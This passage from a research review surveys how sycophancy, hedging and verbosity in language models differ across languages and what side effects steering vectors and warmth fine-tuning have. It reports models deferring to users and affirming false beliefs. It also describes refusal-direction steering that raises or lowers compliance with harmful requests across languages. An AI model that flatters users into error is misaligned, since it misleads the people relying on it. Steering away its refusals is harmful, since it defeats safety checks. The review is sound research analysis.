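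A changed answer counted as true sycophancy if the model had originally been right, and as uninformed deference if it had been wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, uninformed deference made up 41–42% of all trials and true sycophancy 23–32%. A correction that taught this model to keep its original answer would therefore preserve wrong answers more often than right ones.

The next table gives true sycophancy as a share of the answers that were right at first. Each cell has the rate for the misconception questions, then for the exam questions.

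| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 68% | 46% / 69% | 47% / 61% | 53% / 73% | 48% / 61% | 47% / 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% / 63% | 30% / 40% | 46% / 51% | 39% / 44% | 22% / 32% | 10% / 25% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% / 25% | 19% / 14% | 24% / 23% | 16% / 22% | 20% / 27% | 23% / 30% |

These models nearly always answered most accurately in English, but that did not make them less sycophantic in it. Qwen was both most accurate and most sycophantic in English. Across the six languages, accuracy and true sycophancy were positively correlated for every model and both sets of questions, with coefficients from 0.62 to 0.83. Six languages are very few for a correlation, though, and when Pokharel and Agrawal fitted a more careful statistical model, only one of the six combinations of model and question set showed a clear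 link.

These results don't contradict the larger study, because all six languages have plenty of training text. Shah and colleagues mostly asked about opinions and didn't measure the models' knowledge, so some of the agreement they recorded in Lao or Odia could be deference caused by a lack of knowledge. A correction aimed at sycophancy wouldn't fix that, because the model would still lack the knowledge in those languages.

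GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, is the only recent model of the three, and its rates differed by at most 16 points between languages on either set of questions. Qwen's gap of more than 50 points between English and Japanese may be specific to that model, which dates from 2024.

### Agreement in one language only

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) looked for agreement that appears in only one language. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism. In each prompt, the user said that a friend held the opinion and asked the model to agree, disagree or stay neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into five languages and classified the answers.

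The measure is language-exclusive sycophancy. An opinion counts if the model agrees with it in exactly one of the six languages and disagrees or stays neutral in the other five. The rate is the number of such opinions divided by 353.

| Model | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Portuguese | Spanish | Agreed in one language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 8% | 3% | 12% | 6% | 4% | 10% |
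| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 43% | 11% | 43% | 2% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 10% | 25% | 33% |

Across the three models, there were 262 cases where a model agreed in only one language, and that language was English in only 4 of them. Arabic accounted for most of the 262 cases in Claude and GPT-4o mini, and Chinese for nearly half in Gemini. A developer who tested only in English would have missed almost all of these cases. The measure depends on which languages are tested, since adding Catalan, for example, could turn a Spanish-only agreement into one shared by two languages.

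It also counts agreement, which isn't always sycophancy. The models agreed with some opinions that most people would call correct, such as that men and women should have equal rights. And the opinions came from a friend, so a model could disagree without contradicting the user.

The Arabic-only agreements were mostly with anti-feminist and anti-abortion opinions. The Chinese-only ones were mostly with anti-feminist, anti-abortion and pro-atheist opinions. Aldahlawi and colleagues think the models picked up views that were common in their training text. This seems more likely than a general tendency to agree with users, which should produce agreement with both sides. If they are right, a correction that lowered agreement in general would reduce the number of agreements but leave the slant in place.

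All three models date from 2024. The hardest gap to explain is between Spanish (35%) and Portuguese (2%) in Gemini, since the two languages have very similar grammar and a lot of training text. The translations might be responsible. In the one set of sample prompts the paper prints, the Portuguese version asks for the model's position, as the English does, but the Spanish version leaves the question out.

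### What translation changes

Sattigeri tried to measure the effect of translation directly. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) uses 50 prompts in three versions: the English original, a literal Hindi translation and a Hindi version adapted to the culture. In each, a user makes a claim or describes a plan, and the model chooses between an honest reply and an agreeable one. Four small models chose the agreeable reply for 0–8% of the English prompts and 16–20% of the adapted Hindi ones. (The paper gives 21.7% for Llama 3 8B, but its own breakdown lists 10 agreeable choices out of 50.)

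Only one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, was tested on all three versions of the prompts. It chose the agreeable reply 0 times in English, once in literal Hindi and 8 times in adapted Hindi. For this model, switching to Hindi seems to have made little difference by itself, while adapting the prompts seems to have made a large one. With so few prompts, though, the effect of the adaptation could be anywhere from 4 to 26 percentage points.

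Most of the published examples of "cultural adaptation" change the user's register rather than settings or customs. Where the literal translation has मुझे लगता है (*mujhe lagta hai*, "it seems to me"), the adapted version often has मेरा मानना है (*mera manna hai*, "it is my belief"), which is more formal and sounds surer. It is also closer to the "I believe" of the English originals, so the adaptation restores the strength that the user's claim lost in the literal translation. The extra agreement could therefore be a response to formality, to confidence or to both.

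Some of the items are also faulty. In one, the user correctly thinks that India has 28 states, and the reply that counts as sycophantic says that India has only 28 states.

Formality is a plausible cause, because other researchers have found a similar effect in languages other than Hindi. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* tested models in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and reports that a sophisticated tone made some models defer more than an explicit claim of expertise did. It also found significant differences between regional variants of Spanish and of Portuguese, which share most of their grammar.

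If the user's register affects agreement, translating a test from English can change its result, because the translator has to choose how polite the user is. Pokharel and Agrawal asked "Are you sure?" in Spanish with the familiar form (*¿Estás seguro?*) and in French with the polite one (*Êtes-vous sûr ?*). Their Russian prompts are polite, while the Chinese ones use the familiar 你. A difference between a language tested in the familiar form and one tested in the polite form could therefore come from register as well as language.

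The emotional challenge changed even more in the Japanese translation. In English the user says it means a lot to them. In Japanese they say とても助かります (*totemo tasukarimasu*, "it would be a great help"), a phrase common in ordinary work emails. A milder challenge should produce fewer changed answers. But this was only one of four challenges, and even if Qwen had changed its answer every time it was used, its Japanese rate on the misconception questions would have been about 35%, still far below the English 64%.

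The 38-language study has a different problem, because its translations were probably worse in languages with less training text. Shah and colleagues used one machine translation system for high-resource languages and another for the two lower groups. Two volunteers per language checked the translations and gave the same rating 90% of the time, but this agreement doesn't show how natural the translations were.

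### Resource level or grammar

The amount of training text probably matters for the languages with the least of it, where all six models in the 38-language study agreed most. It explains little of the difference among well-resourced languages. English has the most text, yet Qwen gave up more correct answers in English than in any of the other five languages.

Grammar doesn't explain the differences between languages any better. If having to choose a respect level made models more deferential, Japanese should differ from the other languages in the same direction each time. But it had the lowest rate in Qwen and the highest in GPT-5.4 mini on the exam questions, and in Llama its rate was low on one set of questions and unremarkable on the other.

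Gemma 3 provides some evidence against grammar as the main cause of agreement. Mistral agreed 25 points more often in the low-resource group than in the high-resource one. Honorifics could in principle explain this, since the low-resource group includes Hindi and Bengali, which have them. But Hindi grammar is the same for both models, and in Gemma 3 the difference between the groups was less than one point.

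Shah and colleagues tested whether language family and script predicted sycophancy, and found that adding them to resource level explained much more of the variation than resource level alone. This is almost no evidence about the effect of grammar. Their 38 languages belong to ten families and use eighteen scripts, and a statistical model with that many categories will fit 38 numbers well whatever the cause. Japanese, Korean and Turkish are each the only member of their family in the study, so the model can fit each of them exactly without identifying which of their features mattered.

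These studies measured starting levels, and none of them changed a model's internals or counted verb endings. They therefore can't rule out that grammar determines the side effects of a correction, which it could do even if every language started with the same rate of agreement.

### Hedges and how readers take them

Researchers studying hedging have measured readers as well as models. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models rarely say how sure they are unless asked, so each prompt included ten sample answers, five confident and five uncertain. Speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's expressions of certainty and uncertainty as weak, moderate or strong.

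In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases were weak, compared with about 4% in English and 9% in French. Strong phrases made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These differences broadly match linguists' findings about human speakers, who also hedge more in Japanese.

The percentages describe which phrase the model picks when it has to pick one, not how often an assistant hedges in ordinary use. GPT-4o also often ignored the instruction. It gave a usable phrase in only 29% of its English answers but 77% of its Japanese ones, and Rathi and colleagues excluded the rest.

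Part of the Japanese figure comes from how people interpret "I think". Japanese raters called Xだと思う (*X da to omou*, "I think it's X") weak, while French and German raters called *Je pense que c'est X* and *Ich denke, dass es X ist* moderate, although the three phrases are fairly literal translations of one another. A correction that treated them as the same hedge would remove a different amount of doubt in Japanese than in French or German.

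To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to use that answer or look it up themselves. Everyone did half the task in English, so the study compares each person's reliance in two languages.

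Participants relied on confident answers 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Reliance on weak and moderate phrases in French and German did not differ significantly from English. Readers may discount Japanese hedges because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information. The weak category may also have contained milder phrases in Japanese, given how the raters interpreted *to omou*. Milder phrases can't fully explain the difference, because participants also relied more on confident answers in Japanese.

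Register may also have contributed. The most frequent Japanese phrases all end in the plain form, as in *to omou*, whereas an assistant writing to a customer would normally use *to omoimasu*. Nobody knows whether readers would have relied on the polite versions as much.

A model that hedges more in Japanese should lead its readers to rely on it less, but Japanese readers take less notice of each hedge. The table uses invented numbers to show how these two effects could combine.

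| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hedge | 10% | 60% |
| Reliance on hedged answers | 20% | 40% |
| Reliance on other answers | 70% | 80% |
| Reliance overall | 65% | 56% |
| Reliance overall after removing every hedge | 70% | 80% |

If Japanese readers in this example reacted to each kind of answer as English readers do, they would rely on 40% of answers, 25 percentage points below the English rate. Because they react differently, the gap is only 9 points.

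Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often a confident-sounding answer would be both wrong and accepted by readers. They multiplied the share of confident answers that were wrong by the rate at which readers relied on confident answers. The result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures leave out how often each model sounds confident, so they don't show the combined effect of the two differences. The models all date from 2024. Current ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but readers' habits have probably changed less.

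### Removing hedges equally everywhere

No study has removed hedges in several languages and then measured reliance, so what follows is inference. A correction that deletes a hedge usually leaves a plain statement, and readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that 25 participants relied on about 90% of both plain and explicitly confident answers in English, but only about 10% of hedged ones. In the bilingual study, people relied on plain answers even more than on confident ones.

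Deleting every hedge should therefore raise reliance most in the languages where the model hedged most. In the invented example, reliance rises by 5 points in English and 24 in Japanese. If a quarter of the newly trusted answers are wrong, readers accept about one more wrong answer per hundred in English and six more in Japanese. Japanese readers discount hedges, so deleting each one has less effect, but the Japanese answers contain so many more hedges that the total increase is still larger.

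Whether removing hedges does harm depends on how well they indicate which answers are wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, so its hedges carried a little information. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether or not they hedged, so removing their hedges would take away almost no information, though readers would still lose a reason to check the answers.

Too much confidence may also be harder to undo than too little. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI partner whose confidence was miscalibrated in five of the first 20 rounds. When the AI was underconfident in those five, players made the right choice 98% of the time in the later, well-calibrated rounds, compared with 86% when it was overconfident. A developer who isn't sure how much to reduce hedging in a given language therefore has some reason to start with a small reduction.

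In the same study, models that received no special instruction added a phrase about certainty to at most 5% of their factual answers. Zhao and Hawkins found that models hedge too much in polite conversation. The same model could do both, hedging too much in social replies and too little in factual answers, where hedges would help. A correction based only on the number of hedges would reduce them in both kinds of reply.

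Preference training may already discourage hedging unintentionally. Zhou and colleagues gave short answers to an open reward model, which scored plain ones 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. They tested only English. A reward model that penalized hedges as heavily in Japanese would discourage the most common way of phrasing an answer in that language.

### Answer length

Length is harder to compare, because counting words and counting tokens can give opposite results. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 68 questions in English and Norwegian. When question and answer were both in Norwegian, the answers had 20% fewer words but 31% more tokens than when both were in English. Norwegian joins words into compounds, which tokenizers split into more pieces.

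A token limit would therefore cut Norwegian text more than English. At the average rates in this study, 300 tokens hold about 209 English words but only about 129 Norwegian ones. The difference could be larger in Lao or Khmer, where words break into many more tokens.

Answer length also depends on the language of the question. Answers in Norwegian averaged 345 words when the question was in Norwegian and 204 when it was in English. If developers test Norwegian with English prompts that end in a request to answer in Norwegian, they will see much shorter answers than Norwegian users do. Output limits cut off some answers mid-sentence, mostly Norwegian ones, so the real averages are somewhat higher. Most of the models tested date from 2024.

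Other comparisons of length show no simple pattern. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude answered 12 prompts three times in each of six languages. French answers averaged 266 words, English 213 and German 205. French often needs more words than English for the same content, which could account for much of the gap between those two. In *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), one small model wrote 2.5 to 4 times as many characters in Indian languages as in English, while four others, including GPT-4o, wrote about the same amount or less. In the Indian languages, a verbosity correction tuned on English would be too weak for the small model and might be unnecessary for the other four.

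Fewer studies examine whether the models that score answers prefer long ones in every language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared model judges with people in English, Hindi, Norwegian, Urdu and Yoruba. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B favored longer answers about 10 to 11 points more than people did, while two smaller judges favored them slightly less than people did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model rewards verbosity and that newer ones can overcorrect and penalize it.

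Scores can also differ by language for reasons unrelated to length. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave model judges and reward models the same answers in 23 languages and found that answers in lower-resource languages scored higher. A bonus that applied equally to every answer in a language would cancel out in preference training, which uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. But it would matter if a developer used the same cutoff score to select training examples in every language.

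A direct way to reduce response length is to subtract a penalty proportional to it from the reward. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tried this in several languages at once. With the penalty, the trained model won more comparisons in every language when the scoring adjusted for length. Without that adjustment in the scoring, it won slightly fewer in every language except French, so some of the length that the penalty removed had apparently swayed the judge in the model's favor.

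## What else changes when a behavior is corrected in English

Researchers have studied unmodified models in many languages, but the most careful measurements of the side effects of changing a model are in English. All the main experiments below used English prompts and scored English answers.

### Sixty-seven behaviors at once

In the broadest of these measurements, from August 2026, Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviors an assistant might show, such as giving examples, admitting uncertainty, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. They steered three small models toward and away from each behavior and scored the answers on all 67. The results form a table called a cross-effect matrix, in which each cell shows how steering the row's behavior affected the column's behavior.

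The list doesn't mention sycophancy by name, but it does include pushing back on a false premise. It also includes disclosing uncertainty and answering only what the user asked, which are closely related to hedging and verbosity. It has no item for honorifics or forms of address.

The researchers used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behavior, they made a steering vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and counted it as valid only if it reliably changed that behavior. That left 52 valid vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They then found the widest range of strengths at which the model still wrote normal text and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it.

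The 96 test prompts ranged from vague requests ("Book me a flight") to angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions. They had to be varied because a drop in empathy, for example, can only show up on prompts that call for empathy. At each strength, the model answered each prompt four times, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored nearly all the behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4.

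For each prompt and each pair of behaviors, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores. Its slope is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the score. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores for giving examples are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5 (invented numbers). The slope is 1.7 / 10 = 0.17 points per unit of strength, or 0.68 points across the whole range. The cell in the matrix holds the average slope over all the prompts.

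Steering had a statistically significant effect on 33% of the other behaviors in Gemma-3-4B and on about half of them in the other two models. That is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B was over a full point. Steering in a random direction, at 7.5 times the usual strength, moved scores by only about 0.007 points. This control covered just six cells of the matrix with one random seed, but the difference is so large that random disturbance can hardly explain the side effects.

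The scores are less certain. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers almost identically. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's and the judge's rankings met the preset standard for agreement on only four.

### Elaboration against terseness

Most of the side effects are changes in how much the model elaborates. In all three models, a single axis from elaboration to terseness accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. For instance, a vector that made the model volunteer next steps also tended to make it give more examples and explain more background.

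When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B toward answering only what the user had asked, its score for giving examples fell by 0.92 points across the steering range, and its score for taking initiative fell by 0.90. Correcting verbosity this way might therefore remove an example the user needed to understand the answer, along with the unwanted preamble.

The answers changed in content as well as length. The judge might have given long answers higher scores on everything, so the researchers removed the part of each score that answer length alone could predict, and the pattern remained just as strong.

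Written instructions can have similar side effects. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), telling a model to answer like an expert made its answers less efficient. The model added caveats, alternatives and validation steps that were each reasonable but together made the useful part harder to find.

A developer can't predict every side effect from this one pattern. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same when the researchers subtracted the pattern, and in the Gemma models most of the effects on core safety behaviors were largely unrelated to it.

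### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Before releasing a correction, a developer could compare its steering vector with the vectors for behaviors worth preserving. If the sycophancy vector points in a very different direction from a politeness vector, correcting sycophancy should leave politeness intact. Researchers already use this kind of check for refusals.

The similarity between two vectors doesn't predict side effects well. The usual measure, the cosine of the angle between them, explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Low similarity to the refusal vector was no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

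The side effects between two behaviors depend on which one the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. The angle between two behaviors' vectors is the same whichever one is steered, so no measure based on that angle can predict both effects correctly.

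For the three habits, testing how correcting one affects another is little help in predicting the effect in the other direction. For example, a developer who finds that shortening answers also reduces hedging can't assume that reducing hedging will shorten the answers.

### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the side effects of a vector without using it. Their method takes four steps:

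1. The model writes between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers with no steering, and the judge scores them on all 67 behaviors.
2. For each behavior, the researchers fit a probe, a list of weights *r* that estimates the score from the activations in a later layer.
3. They fit a map *W* that predicts the activations in that later layer from those in the layer where steering would take place, four or five layers earlier.
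4. They multiply the steering vector *v* by the map to estimate how the push will look when it reaches the later layer, and then apply the probe. The forecast is *r* · (*Wv*).

A positive forecast means the affected behavior should increase, and a negative one means it should decrease. The method represents the steered behavior as a vector and the affected one as a probe, so its forecast for how steering behavior A changes behavior B can have the opposite sign from its forecast for how steering B changes A.

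The forecasts ranked the side effects better than chance, but their rank correlation with the measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Plain cosine similarity predicted the sign correctly 66–75% of the time, nearly as often as the new method, and the difference could be due to chance. The new method has clearer advantages in ranking the effects and in covering behaviors that have no working steering vector. But the top tenth of its predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest effects. Listing the behaviors that steering usually changes most, whatever the vector, would have found more of them. The forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but the developer would still need to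 run the tests.

### Agreement with true statements

The scores in the matrix cover whole styles of answering. A narrower side effect of correcting sycophancy is that the model stops agreeing with users who are right. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steering made Llama-3-8B less willing to agree that the Earth is round. The paper shows why an ordinary test would have missed this.

The experiment covered 25 topics, each with two opposed statements. For example, a user told the model in one conversation that cats are better than dogs and in another that dogs are better than cats, and the model usually agreed with both. A standard factual evaluation would include only the false statement from each pair, such as "the Earth is flat". The model accepted these less than 6% of the time even without steering. Because that rate could hardly fall, the correction looked harmless on the false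 statements, and the damage appeared only in the model's answers to the true ones.

As the correction's strength increased, the harm grew more slowly than the benefit. At a strength of 1, the model agreed with 33% of the statements on sycophantic topics and 78% of the true ones. At a strength of 2, it agreed with 9% and 72%. At a strength of 4, the output began to collapse.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the dose. The model's initial 93% agreement on sycophantic topics came from a prompt that told it to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the rate was 5%. Yet steering did more damage under the neutral prompt, where there was almost no sycophancy to correct. At a strength of 1, it cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% under the casual prompt. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because agreement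 was only 78% in the dose test at the same strength under the casual prompt.

These results come from one small model. The same method barely worked on Mistral-7B, where sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%, so the experiment couldn't show whether the side effect occurs in that model too.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with a different kind of vector. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, they steered two larger models with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which had not been built to target sycophancy. Vectors for three critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. They then gave Qwen eight true and eight false claims, and it stated the correct fact all 16 times with each of the Skeptic, Judge and purpose-built vectors.

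Eight true claims are too few to rule out the earlier problem. If steering made a model reject one true statement in five, it would still accept all eight about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), assuming the claims are independent. The scoring was also more lenient, since an answer passed if it contained the correct fact, whether or not the model agreed with the user. In Qwen, random vectors of the same strength reduced sycophancy too, though by less on average, so part of the effect may come from adding any vector of that strength.

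### Steering agreement and praise separately

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports much cleaner results. It treats sycophantic agreement (accepting a false claim), genuine agreement (accepting a true one) and sycophantic praise as three behaviors, each with its own steering vector. In a typical prompt, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's opinion. The experiment used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the prompt didn't suggest an answer.

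In Qwen3-30B, steering along the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers. No other behavior changed by more than 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering along the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

Most of these tests made the model more sycophantic, because it started out giving almost no sycophantic answers to such easy questions. Developers want to reduce sycophancy, which the experiment tested on harder questions about common misconceptions. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation on these questions 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered that rate by less than a tenth, to 45.3%, but the effect was selective, since genuine agreement only fell from 6.2% to 6.0%.

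Training can also move different kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions, which a single sycophancy score would hide. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. In SmolLM3, supervised fine-tuning reduced how often the model gave up correct answers under pressure, from 66% to 53%, but raised agreement with users' opinions from 71% to 92% and social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings, from 41% to 77%. The results also weaken the claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, since it raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons.

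### How both results could be true

In one experiment, steering against sycophancy also reduced justified agreement, but in the other, sycophancy and justified agreement could be changed separately. The researchers built the vectors differently in the two experiments, which may be enough to explain the different results.

In a toy model, each activation has two numbers, one for whether the language model agrees with the user and one for whether the user's claim is true.

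| Answer | User's claim | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | False | (1, −1) |
| Genuine agreement | True | (1, 1) |
| Correct disagreement | False | (−1, −1) |
| Mistaken disagreement | True | (−1, 1) |

The dual-stance experiment compared all the agreeing answers with all the disagreeing ones. In the toy model this gives (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). The truth of the claim cancels out, so subtracting the vector lowers both kinds of agreement equally.

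*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared each behavior with the average of the other three. The difference is (1.33, −1.33) for sycophantic agreement and (1.33, 1.33) for genuine agreement. These vectors are at right angles, so a developer can subtract the first without moving the model along the second.

The second kind of vector works only in layers where the model has already computed whether the claim is true. In earlier layers, the second number would be zero for every answer, and the two vectors would be identical. Measurements of Qwen3-30B fit this well. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99, and nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a cosine of about 0.07. The dual-stance experiment steered a different model at layer 8, but it found the same side effect at layer 16, so depth is probably not the whole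 explanation.

The dual-stance paper reported that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions even at layer 8. But most of the sycophantic answers were about tastes, such as preferring cats or dogs, while the factual ones were about topics such as the shape of the Earth. Some of the distance between the regions could therefore reflect the difference in subject matter.

If this account is right, developers should label their examples by whether the user is correct, not just by whether the model agrees. That helps with facts but not with matters of taste, where there is no right answer to label. The approach also depends on finding a suitable place to steer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports better results from steering attention heads than from steering other components. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026)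 found no usable direction for giving in under pushback, and warns that vectors made from the usual number of examples can overfit.

### Training models to be warm

Fine-tuning has side effects of this kind too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer and then measured their accuracy. For training data, they took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same.

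The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The increases were larger when the user was sad or wrong.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
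| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages and presumably describes the worse cases. It also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user said that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had died in Berlin. The warm model said that many people believed in the escape and declassified documents supported the idea.

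Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on knowledge. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, although Cheung and Yang (2026) found in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training made models easier to persuade to give harmful answers.

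As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. A developer correcting flattery and verbosity might do something similar. Error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not cause the mistakes, and making an assistant blunter in English doesn't have to make it less accurate.

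Giving a model a written instruction to be warm, without any training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points in Qwen-32B when the user stated a wrong belief.

### What this suggests about Korean and German

The side effects on content may well occur in other languages wherever the model uses the same features as it does for English, so a correction for verbosity could also remove examples from its Korean answers. None of these studies tested that.

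Register is harder to predict because the English results support two opposite predictions. A less deferential model might start using intimate Korean endings, as in 틀렸어. But the warm answers in the *Nature* study were also informal, like a close friend's, so a correction that removes that warmth might make the model more distant and lead it to use the formal 틀렸습니다. In German, the first change would favor *du* and the second *Sie*.

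Measuring warmth in such languages would also be awkward. Ibrahim and colleagues scored warmth by comparing how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". In English, this score reflects tone and vocabulary. In Korean, people usually use different verb endings with friends and strangers, so the score would partly measure speech level, and a model could score as warmer just by using less polite verb endings.

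The forecasting method might be easier to adapt. A developer would need a probe for speech level, but could train it on ordinary Korean answers because the verb endings that mark it are visible in the text. Extending the whole cross-effect matrix to several languages would take far more work. Ong and colleagues found that most of their effects were nearly linear, but a straight line would fit verb endings badly if they change at a threshold.

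The translator's choice of speech level could affect these tests too. A translator could put "You are a friend having a casual conversation" into Korean at either the intimate or the polite level, and the same correction could look harmless in one version and harmful in the other.

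## Steering vectors taken from one language and applied in another

A developer who builds a steering vector from English examples and leaves it on for Korean users assumes that the two languages share some of the model's internal representations. Researchers have tested that assumption with vectors for refusal, personas, tool use, sentiment and figures of speech. None of the experiments below steered flattery, hedging or response length, so their results apply to those habits only by analogy.

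Studies of this kind often conflate three findings. The first is that the vectors are aligned, so one built from Korean examples points in nearly the same direction as one built from English examples. The second is that the English vector transfers, so it changes the target behavior in Korean. The third is that the side effects match, so the English vector changes other behaviors by similar amounts in both languages. None of these guarantees the others. For example, an English sycophancy vector could be aligned with the Korean one and stop the flattery in both languages, but still remove polite verb endings in Korean.

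### Refusal in 14 languages

The best evidence for sharing across languages comes from refusals of harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages and computed a refusal vector for each of the 14. The vectors were roughly parallel. Adding the English, German or Thai vector brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most of the languages. Steering in the opposite direction also transferred across languages.

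Transfer worked in Korean and Japanese, among other languages, so a grammar that makes speakers choose a level of respect does not prevent it. But refusal may transfer more easily than flattery. Whether a request is harmful depends mostly on its content, which translation preserves, while flattery depends on how one person addresses another.

The unmodified models also behaved differently across languages, even though the vectors were parallel. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. In all three models compared, Korean and Japanese had the highest rates after Yoruba. The cause could be grammar, but it could also be machine translation, which Wang and colleagues used to translate the requests from English and the answers back into English for scoring.

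The paper's explanation is that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. The activations for harmful and harmless requests differ in the same direction in each language, but in some languages they lie closer together, so the model's own refusal signal is weaker.

### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very little text available, and adding the vector worked least well there. To test whether Yoruba was a special case, Ivanova repeated the experiment in October 2026 with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B (*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, 2026).

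| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Complied after adding the English refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

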